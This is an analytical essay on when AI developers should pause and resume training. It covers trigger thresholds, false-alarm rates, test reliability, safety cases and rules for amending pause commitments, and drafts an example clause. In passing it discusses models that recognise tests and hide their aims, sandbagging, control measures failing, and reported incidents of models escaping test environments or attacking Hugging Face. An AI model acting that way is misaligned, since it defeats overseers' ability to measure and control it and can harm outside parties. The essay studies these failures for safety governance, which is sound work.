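A trigger has to leave enough time to stop, much as a reactor is set to shut down before it reaches its safety limit. In an example with invented figures, a model's score for some dangerous ability doubles every 16 weeks during training, and harm becomes likely at a score of 100. The developer tests every 8 weeks, takes 4 weeks to interpret a result, and takes another 4 to approve and complete a halt.

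Four weeks is a realistic time for settling a result, since OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra was Critical. Most of the delay comes from people making the decision, because OpenAI can reportedly carry out the stop itself in seconds.

In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and improves for 8 weeks before the next test. It then improves for 8 more before the halt takes effect, so its ability doubles over the whole 16 weeks. The test might also read a third too low, in which case the true ability is 1.5 times the score. The highest safe trigger is therefore

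danger level ÷ (error factor × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)) = 100 ÷ (1.5 × 2^(16 ÷ 16)) = 33.

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| As above | 33 |
| Ability doubles every 8 weeks | 17 |
| The developer tests every 2 weeks | 43 |
| The developer halts first and settles the result afterwards | 40 |
| The test is always accurate | 50 |

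Faster progress makes the largest difference. If ability starts doubling every 8 weeks and the developer leaves its trigger at 33, the model could reach 200 before the halt takes effect. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that its rate of progress had doubled. A developer in that position would have to halve its triggers or shorten its delays to keep the same protection.

However, a trigger this cautious can halt development earlier than necessary. If the test is accurate, a model that scores 33 is still about 25 weeks from the danger level, so a halt 8 weeks later comes about four months early. The calculation also assumes that the danger level is known to be 100. If it might be as low as 50, the trigger falls from 33 to 17, and a developer could reasonably object to stopping so early because of a guess.

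### When most alarms are false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It catches 18 dangerous models and misses 2. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models, so 98 of its 116 alarms, or 84 percent, are false.

A second test of the same quality lets the developer choose which kind of error to reduce, provided that the two tests err independently.

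| Stop when | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The only test gives an alarm | 2 | 98 |
| Both of two tests give an alarm | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Either of two tests gives an alarm | 0.2 | 186 |

If the two tests disagree, their results cancel out, and the odds return to 1 dangerous model for every 49 safe ones, as they were before testing. Stopping on a split result therefore makes sense only if missing one dangerous model is worse than stopping 49 safe ones.

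Two people who accept the same test results could still disagree about a pause if they disagree about how often a missed model would cause severe harm. Counting only money, suppose that a needless pause costs $1 billion and that every missed model causes $200 billion of damage, about where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins. The developer should then stop, because 49 needless pauses cost $49 billion, less than the damage from one missed model. But if only one missed model in ten causes that damage, the average loss from a miss is $20 billion, and stopping costs more than it saves.

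False alarms become a smaller share of all alarms as models grow more capable. Once 200 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the single test gives 180 true alarms and 80 false ones. But by then staff may have learned to ignore the test. Hopkins quotes a witness from the Deepwater Horizon who became "somewhat immune" to gas alarms after hearing so many. Most of those alarms came from gas that drilling routinely releases, so ignoring them was understandable but unsafe.

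### How reliable the early measurements are now

These calculations require a test that still gives useful results near the trigger. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. After a perfect score, the test cannot measure further improvement. OpenAI was also concerned about *contamination*, which occurs when a model scores higher than its ability warrants because it saw test material during training.

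OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Replacing the test was sensible, but a trigger level set for the old test would not carry over to the new one. A 20-task test is also imprecise. If a model has an even chance of passing each task, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or 11 percentage points, so it could easily score 40% or 60% by luck.

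Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Measuring AI's share of AI research avoids some of these problems because it concerns real work, but the share is hard to define. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents have automated most of a company's research when losing them would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. This is hard to measure because no company will try it. The paper also describes a further threshold, at which agents could improve to catastrophic abilities within about a year with little computation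 or human help, but declines to propose a metric for it. It calls both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

Anthropic has since estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家 reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and other internal documents. Claude analyzed how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation.

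This is a serious attempt, but a trigger based on it would rely on an AI system's rating of its own importance. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. The figure rose so quickly that a company checking it twice a year could have missed the entire increase.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Google reported in October that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI speeds up many tasks while slower ones still limit overall progress, or if AI's contribution grew in the weeks between them. A trigger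 shared by Anthropic and Google might have stopped only Anthropic, and outsiders could not have told whether the companies' research differed or only how they measured it.

### A pair of triggers, and a default for unclear results

One response to unreliable early signs is to attach light requirements to an early trigger and stricter ones to a later trigger. Similarly, Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements.

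In the example where ability doubles every 8 weeks, a score of 17 would require the developer to start testing every 2 weeks and be ready to complete a halt within 1 week, instead of stopping training. With another 4 weeks to settle a result, the total delay falls from 16 weeks to 7, so the score that stops training can rise from 17 to 36. False alarms at the early trigger then lead to some extra testing rather than a pause. But if the developer puts off the preparations when the model reaches 17, the old delays remain, and a trigger at 36 could let the model reach more than twice the danger level.

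The late trigger could also be a recorded event, such as a model reaching an outside computer without permission. Such an event is much harder to dispute than a test score, and it covers dangers the tests missed. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical in cybersecurity. But outsiders may already have been harmed by the time this kind of trigger fires, so it is better as a backup than as the only rule.

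The developer also needs a default for unclear results. If "cannot rule out" counts as crossed, the developer halts first and investigates afterwards, which raised the safe trigger from 33 to 40 in the table. The larger benefit is that the developer then has a strong reason to resolve unclear results quickly, because training can't resume until it does. If training could continue in the meantime, the developer would have little reason to run a better test, since the result could only force a halt.

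Pausing by default when tests can't rule out a dangerous ability leads to more needless pauses, especially as models improve. Once models succeed at every quick test, those tests can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, and the default stops every new model. Anthropic was close to this position on biological weapons, but it could apply stronger safeguards as a precaution. An indefinite halt would have been far more burdensome, and the pressure to abandon the default would have grown with every unclear result. A developer could reduce that pressure by stopping only the training likely to increase the ability in doubt, though it would have to judge which training that is.

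## Evidence that would justify resuming

A developer that halts whenever it cannot rule out danger also needs a way to start again, or a single unclear result could stop it for good. Five things would support a restart:

1. The developer understands why the trigger fired.
2. Its fix works in tests.
3. Someone independent agrees that the work can restart.
4. The work restarts in stages, with a new trigger at each stage.
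5. The developer has measured the original trigger again.

A developer can have any one of these without the others. Before its August 2026 restart, for example, OpenAI described a fix and planned some smaller training runs but named no outside reviewer.

### What each one adds

The cause of an incident determines the repair. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment and reaches the internet. If a badly configured firewall let it out, repairing the firewall may be enough. But if training rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, it may look for another way out, and the repaired firewall will only delay it. Both explanations might fit the same log of the escape.

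Before resuming, a developer should show that its fix works in tests and, from its logs, that the fix covers all the work it wants to restart. Anthropic introduced classifiers against bioweapon misuse in May 2025, but they did not run on some of its traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed this gap.

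An outside reviewer can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because of its own later tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. A rule for resuming development should require the reviewer either to endorse the developer's evidence or to publish whatever else it relied on.

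The reviewer also needs independence, access and time. Anthropic does not allow review by organisations with a financial interest in the company, or by individuals with close personal relationships with anyone there. These rules are sensible for a restart too. Access has improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Time may be harder to get, because a paused developer will want an answer quickly.

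*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes staged approvals for a project run by the US government. The technical team would have to justify going ahead before pre-training, before post-training, before internal use and before giving the model any new permissions. A board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need increasingly senior approval. Early stages can have very sensitive triggers because little is lost by stopping a run that has barely begun.

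If the original trigger was a capability score, the model will probably score as high as before, but measuring it again shows whether the ability grew during work that the pause allowed. A test with the safeguards switched on shows how much of that ability a user can still reach. However, the old test may no longer be usable. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models have reached the ceiling of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, as Astra did on ExploitBench. A developer that switches tests should run both on some older models so that others can compare the scores.

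### Why finding no danger is weak evidence

A clean test result is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the test. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 9 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, a pass lowers the chance only to 44 percent. A developer could estimate the catch rate by training models with hidden flaws and seeing how many of those models the test catches.

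After a trigger has fired, it is fairer to require the developer to show that the model is safe than to require critics to show that it is dangerous. There is already some evidence of danger, and the developer controls the model and the records that outsiders would need to investigate it. The burden of proof also affects whether the developer benefits from weak tests. A test too weak to find anything helps the developer if critics must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety.

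The drawback of requiring a developer to prove safety is that it may be unable to do so even if the model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and still wants a strict requirement to demonstrate safety. She thinks a watertight demonstration may not be possible for very advanced models by the time developers can train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

### How many clean tests are enough?

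Suppose a model has a chance *p* of failing in any one trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians look for the rate that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

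p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 470,000 |

As in a clinical trial, the developer must choose the number of trials in advance.

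Passing a small test is weak evidence. In an earlier example, work could resume only after a model failed to break into twenty new test networks. A model that failed on all twenty could still have a true success rate as high as 14 percent. Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's stricter simulation, which gives an upper bound of about 1.3 percent on its attack rate there.

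Even 300,000 trials without a failure may not be enough for a model that a company uses constantly. Anthropic has analysed more than a billion actions by its own agents. If each trial represented one action, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10,000 failures in a billion actions. That might be tolerable if each failure deleted a file, but not if each were a successful attack on a power grid.

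### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios and makes 30 slight variations of each. If the model behaves the same way in every variation of a scenario, the 300 trials contain only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26 percent rather than 1 percent.

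Running more trials doesn't reveal failures in situations the tests omit. If a model fails half the time in a situation that makes up 1 percent of real use, that situation alone gives it an overall failure rate of 0.5 percent. A million trials that omit the situation and produce no failures would suggest an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is more than 1,600 times too low.

Attackers make this worse because they look for situations where a model fails. Even the paid jailbreak testers Finke describes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* spent less time on the model than the public does after a release.

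Clean trials are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises 90 percent of them and always behaves well in those, only 30 of 300 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in such situations is then about 10 percent. If it recognises every test, the trials give no upper bound, and the developer may not know which case applies.

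METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of testing might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model paused before release has no such record, and a staged restart is one of the few ways to build it.

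### Safety cases

A developer needs to combine all this evidence into an argument that others can examine. Other industries have done this with safety cases, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces much of the current work on safety cases for frontier AI to two 2024 papers, one by Clymer et al. and one by Buhl et al. These safety cases mostly use three kinds of argument.

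| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | How it weakens as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm | It fails tests of the necessary abilities | It starts to pass them |
| Control | The model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it | A *red team*, testers who play the attacker, cannot get past the safeguards | The model may find attacks that the red team missed |
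| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but would not | It behaves well in tests, and its training gives no reason to expect otherwise | It may recognise the tests and hide its aims |

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will both fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both depend on the model's abilities staying below some level. Control becomes hard to justify once a model is about as capable as human experts, because a human red team can no longer show the worst it could do. The remaining option is to argue that the model is trustworthy, which is probably the hardest of the three to demonstrate.

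If a capability test triggered the pause, the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, unless the test was wrong. The developer must instead show that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not try.

The developer could also ask another AI system to judge the evidence, but that system might have the same flaws. Clymer and colleagues advise against this unless the developer has a compelling reason to trust the second system.

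Google DeepMind published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both a basic understanding of its own situation and skill at stealth equal to that of the best humans to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the argument and reported on their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

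Some real disasters have involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. An AI with access to similar systems might therefore cause severe harm without being especially good at hiding.

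The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini could not match top humans at stealth on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability in real use. Google had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Barrett and colleagues also wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it. After a restart, that behaviour could serve as the new trigger for a pause.

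Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to rest on the developer's failure to find problems in a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because planes don't crash in tests. By that standard, a paused developer should also explain what it has changed about how it trains models. That explanation would help with the gaps in testing, though engineers understand how a design choice affects an engine far better than anyone understands how training affects a model.

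A safety case can also look convincing to people who don't understand it, especially if an AI system helped write it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers state which parts of a case they could defend themselves and which they take on trust. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. Before a restart, an executive who could not explain why the fix should work would have to get an explanation, justify relying on someone else, or wait.

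The researchers tried part of this method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They could not make a convincing case for deploying the agent as planned, so they added controls and asked only for a decision on whether to invest in further controls and evidence. Similarly, a paused developer that cannot justify restarting everything could ask to restart one small training run.

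### How safe is safe enough?

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to resume, because they apply different standards. Some would wait for proof or scientific consensus. Others would resume once the risk fell below a stated level, or once resuming was safer than letting rivals lead frontier development.

The argument for requiring proof of safety before resuming is that a mistake could be irreversible. If a capable model can deceive its testers, it could pass any number of tests without being safe, but a mathematical proof does not depend on the model's cooperation. Finke describes one proposal in which researchers would extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove that they meet stated safety requirements. However, many AI developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach, and a proof covers only the requirements someone thought to write down. Relying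 on consensus avoids the need for a formal proof but raises the same problems of definition as international agreements.

A stated limit on risk is a less demanding and more familiar standard. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that American reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below once in 10,000 years, and wants her proposed board to set comparable limits for AI. Such a limit allows some risk, since nothing is perfectly safe, and a developer cannot loosen it by pointing to its rivals. But while reactor engineers can base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves, an AI developer has no comparable data on catastrophes. Its estimate would therefore depend heavily on judgment, and the limit would be of little use if reasonable estimates fell on both sides of it.

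Anthropic gives the main argument for judging a developer's risk against what its rivals would do, which is that society faces the combined risk from all developers. Suppose a careless company, alone at the frontier, would create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If a careful company resumes development, its models add 2 percentage points, but the careless company copies its safety research, which removes 3. Resuming therefore lowers the total risk to 9 percent.

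Suppose two companies use the same figures and each believes it is the careful one. Both resume, and the risk is 9 percent, even if it would have been 1 percent had both stayed paused. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of this outcome, in which each company acts recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Comparisons can also hide a steady rise in risk. Developers compare a new model with human performance, their own last model or a competitor's, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If each model may be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the risk after ten increases is about 2.6 times its starting level, even though every model passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning a possible slippery slope, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards.

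Comparisons are still useful for measuring what AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, as long as the result is given as an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against misuse of the comparison with competitors. If the company relies on that comparison while the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These commitments make the company's reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must stay paused.

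A developer could narrow the dispute by publishing, before each restart, the failure rate it expects in real use and, later, the actual rate. If its predictions held up over several generations of models, a stated risk level would become more credible. If new kinds of failure kept appearing, there would be more reason to wait for proof. Even a good record would mostly cover small failures, however, and a deceptive model might behave well until the stakes were high.

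The argument about rivals depends on what they do when one developer stops. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pre-training run until January give researchers a chance to find out. Audited computing records could show whether other developers sped up, slowed down or carried on. It would also help to know whether safety researchers need the newest models. If they learn nearly as much from older ones, a careful developer loses less by staying paused.

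## Rules for changing the commitment, and a full clause written out

What researchers learn from each pause will be a reason to revise the rules for the next one. A trigger that nobody can change will soon rely on tests that every new model passes, but a developer has hardly bound itself if it can rewrite the trigger on the day it fires. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it should be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", but not to change policies in general. Nobody can check a company's motives, though, so a procedure for changes has to control who decides, when a change takes effect and what the public sees.

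### How the existing procedures compare

| Rule | Who proposes and approves a change | Notice before it takes effect | Can it cover work already under way? | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust | None | Yes | New text by the day it takes effect, with a changelog |
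| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it, and the chief executive or a designee decides | None | Yes | No stated duty, though version 2 has a change log |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Several named officers can propose it, and the legal department runs the process | None | Yes | Reasons for material changes, up to 30 days afterwards |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer does both | None | Yes | Full text and changelog to the AI Office within five business days |
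| A drug trial's plan | The sponsor, which must deal with the FDA | The FDA hears first, except in emergencies | Yes, but a change made after seeing results damages the trial's credibility | The FDA receives the new plan |
| A reactor's trip setpoint | The operator proposes it, and the NRC approves it | Usually 30 days for comments and 60 to request a hearing | Yes, but the old setpoint applies until the NRC approves | Public application and decision |

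The four AI procedures differ mainly in their paperwork. None requires approval from outside the company or stops a developer from changing the threshold for a model it is already testing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the longest list of people who may propose a change, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel. Two boards see material updates "for oversight", but the text does not require their consent. OpenAI's promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which has no 30-day rule of its own, so outsiders would have to rely on California's law to learn why OpenAI had changed it.

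The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more specific about when to reconsider a framework. A developer must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. It must also record any failures to follow the framework. But the Code doesn't restrict whether the resulting changes loosen or tighten the framework. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but this doesn't freeze the text, because the developer can update it again the next day. METR's template for frameworks has headings for when to reassess, what to assess and a changelog, but none for notice or outside approval.

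A change can follow the rules and still let down people who relied on the old text. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the 2026 rewrite as a matter of trust. It points out that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments. Karnofsky had always thought of the first policy as a "v1" and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". A developer could avoid much of this dispute by stating from the start which parts of a commitment it may change, and how.

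### Changing the meaning without changing the text

A developer can also reinterpret a commitment without changing its text. The clearest example comes from February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework requires before large-scale internal use of such a model.

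OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained that the safeguards were needed only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this autonomy.

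The plain wording of OpenAI's framework favours the critics. The words "in conjunction with" give the new reading some basis, but they appear in the description of one risk from such models, and the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The new reading also made the decision depend on something OpenAI admitted it could not measure definitively. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

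The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model, so it gave no notice and applied the new reading to the model in dispute. It could instead have amended the framework and published its reasons within 30 days, as California's law allows, but that would have meant conceding that the old text required more.

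California's law may favour reinterpretation. A developer must publish a justification for a "material modification" of its framework, but it can argue that a clarification is not one. The law also bans false statements about compliance but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer can defend itself more easily if its rule is ambiguous.

Vague wording causes trouble inside a company too. Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what its ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, while others thought the standard was lower. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment put the lower standard in writing, which at least let critics see what had changed, when, and why.

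Interpretation can also make a rule stricter, as the Shuttle task group's reading of the foam condition did. The group chose that reading, so NASA could not substitute an easier one.

### Ways to make loosening harder

A notice period gives outsiders time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic issued versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy 27 to 43 days apart. With a 90-day notice period, the definition it adopted on 8 July would have taken effect on 6 October, and the August Risk Report would have had to use the previous one. But a notice period also keeps a bad rule in force for another 90 days, which is dangerous if the rule is too lenient, so it should apply only to changes that loosen the rule.

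The same distinction works for outside approval, but people will argue about which changes count as loosening. Anthropic's revised threshold for biological weapons, for instance, required more of the model but covered less destructive weapons. One way to decide is to apply the old and new wording to stored results from earlier models. If any result would have stopped work under the old wording but not under the new, the change is a loosening. When past results can't settle whether a change is a loosening, the safer default is to treat it as one.

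Under Anthropic's milder rule for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Whether a change breaks the rule depends on the company's reason for it, and a company that has missed a goal can usually find a more acceptable reason to give.

A freeze prevents a developer from loosening a rule after seeing how a model performs. As in a drug trial, the freeze has to begin before the results arrive, which for AI means the first day of training, because staff watch a model's scores throughout. The freeze should still allow stricter rules. Otherwise, a developer could start a small training run early to lock in lenient terms.

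An expiry date forces a developer to reconsider an old rule, but if the duty lapses when the developer does nothing, it can end a pause by waiting. A scheduled review avoids this by leaving the old rule in force until someone replaces it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended this approach for the Code itself. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests a review about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases.

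Finally, a rule can specify who interprets it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does this, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a particular model, but both are internal to their companies. An outside interpreter who published each ruling would make it harder for a company to reinterpret the same words for its next model.

The interpreter also needs a principle for doubtful cases. The EU Code calls for "purposive interpretation", or reading its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing serious risks. That helps with gaps, but two sides can disagree about what the aim requires. In contract law, courts often apply a blunter principle and read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If a pause rule were read this way, doubtful wording would require a stop.

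### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an original illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It covers only one danger, a model's ability to break into computer networks.

> 1. Every four weeks during training, an outside tester appointed by the company will test how many of 40 secret test networks each frontier model can break into, using a version of the model that does not refuse requests.
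> 2. If the model breaks into 8 or more, the company will, within 48 hours, stop training it and stop all internal use of it except safety tests.
> 3. The tester alone decides the score and will publish it within seven days.
> 4. Training and internal use may restart when the company has published its new safeguards and the tester reports that the model, with those safeguards on, failed to break into any of 300 new networks. The company may take this test at most once every 60 days. After a restart, the trigger for that model is four networks above its latest score.
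> 5. The company may tighten this clause at any time. To loosen it, the company must give 90 days' public notice, publish the old text and its reasons for the change, and get the tester's consent. A loosened clause does not apply to any model that the tester has already begun to test.
> 6. This clause lapses after two years unless the company renews it.

The trigger of 8 leaves room for the model to improve between tests, assuming severe harm becomes likely at around 24. The trigger has to rise after a restart, or it would fire again at the next test.

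### Where the wording holds and where it fails

If a model breaks into seven networks, the words "8 or more" make it clear that training may continue. But luck affects the score. A model that can break into 20 percent of such networks on average, exactly the trigger level, would score 7 or lower about 44 percent of the time.

OpenAI deals with this problem through judgment. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, then considers all the evidence. This led OpenAI to cautiously treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. The same freedom would let a less cautious company excuse a score just above the threshold.

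A fixed rule for close results is harder to abuse. If a score of 5, 6 or 7 stopped work until a single retest, and work resumed only if the retest score was 4 or lower, work on the model at the trigger level would be allowed to continue about 10 percent of the time instead of 44. Work on a model with half that ability would stop needlessly about 37 percent of the time, though more than half of those stops would end with the retest.

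Next, suppose the tester discovers that descriptions of some test networks were in the model's training data. The clause says the networks must be secret but has no rule for what happens if they leak. After a score of 12, the company would argue that the trigger had never fired, and it might have an incentive to leak the networks itself. An invalid test should therefore stop work until a valid one replaces it. OpenAI's framework has a similar default for models that deliberately do badly on tests. If testers cannot overcome the problem, they are to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

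If a rival releases a similar model during a halt, the first five points still hold, because none of them mentions rivals. The sixth fails, because a halt that began in the clause's last month would end as soon as the company declined to renew the clause, and a rival's success would be a strong reason to decline.

A commitment with no exceptions may also be unrealistic. GovAI describes how Anthropic widened its own exception. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

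METR's original proposal for such policies would have made an exception embarrassing to use, because the company would have had to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that this admission would alarm anyone, and fears it would teach other developers that they can drop commitments that become inconvenient. He may well be right about how people would react, but a short exception granted by an outsider, unlike an amendment, leaves the rule in place for the next model.

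The wording is weakest when a company redefines its threshold in the middle of training. The freeze applies only to a model that "the tester has begun to test", so the company could watch its own scores for the first four weeks and announce a looser threshold before the tester arrived. It would still need 90 days and the tester's consent, but it could avoid both by calling the change a clarification, since nobody has the job of deciding what "loosen" means. It could also copy the model, give the copy a new name and continue training the copy, because the halt covers only "it", which can be read as the original model.

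Pressure on whoever judges the trigger is harder to fix with wording. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" inside Anthropic, because crossing certain thresholds would have required a pause. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. His solution was to remove the pause, so that the company would have less to lose by admitting a danger. Another option is to keep the pause and have the measurement done by an outside tester, who would not bear the losses from a pause.

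The company cannot overrule the score, because "the tester alone decides." But the tester is "appointed by the company," so the company can choose a more agreeable one next time. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to exclude outside reviewers that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, which is sensible but may leave few candidates. A fixed term for the tester would help, as would sending each score to someone else at the same time as the company, so that the company cannot negotiate over it first.

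### The revised clause

The revision adds an *arbiter*, an outsider whom the company names in advance to interpret the clause and approve exceptions.

> 1. Every four weeks from the first day of training, an outside tester will have a version of each frontier model that does not refuse requests try to break into 40 new test networks. The trigger is breaking into 8 of them.
> 2. If a model reaches its trigger, the company will, within 48 hours, stop training it and any model built from it, and stop using them internally except for safety tests.
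> 3. A score one to three below the trigger, or an invalid test, also stops this work until the model has had one valid retest. A retest score of three below the trigger or higher counts as reaching it.
> 4. The tester will send scores to the company and the arbiter at the same time and publish them within seven days.
> 5. Work may restart when the company has published its new safeguards and the safeguarded model has failed to break into any of 300 new test networks. The company may try this test once every 60 days. The model's new trigger is four above its latest score.
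> 6. A rival's release does not end a stop. The arbiter may grant one published exception of 30 days.
> 7. Changes that tighten this clause apply at once. Changes that loosen it need 90 days' public notice, published reasons and the arbiter's consent, and never apply to models already in training. Any wording or interpretation under which an earlier result would no longer stop work counts as loosening.
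> 8. The arbiter settles disputes over wording. Until then, the disputed wording is treated as requiring a stop.
> 9. The company cannot dismiss the tester or arbiter during their three-year terms. This clause has no expiry date.

The clause still has weaknesses. If a model recognises every test, the tester might have to declare all of them invalid, and training would never resume. The clause doesn't state how much recognition makes a test invalid, because nobody yet knows the right threshold. The company still chooses the arbiter, and it pays both the arbiter and the tester. A determined board could also break the clause unless a contract or a law made it enforceable.

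### The case against precision

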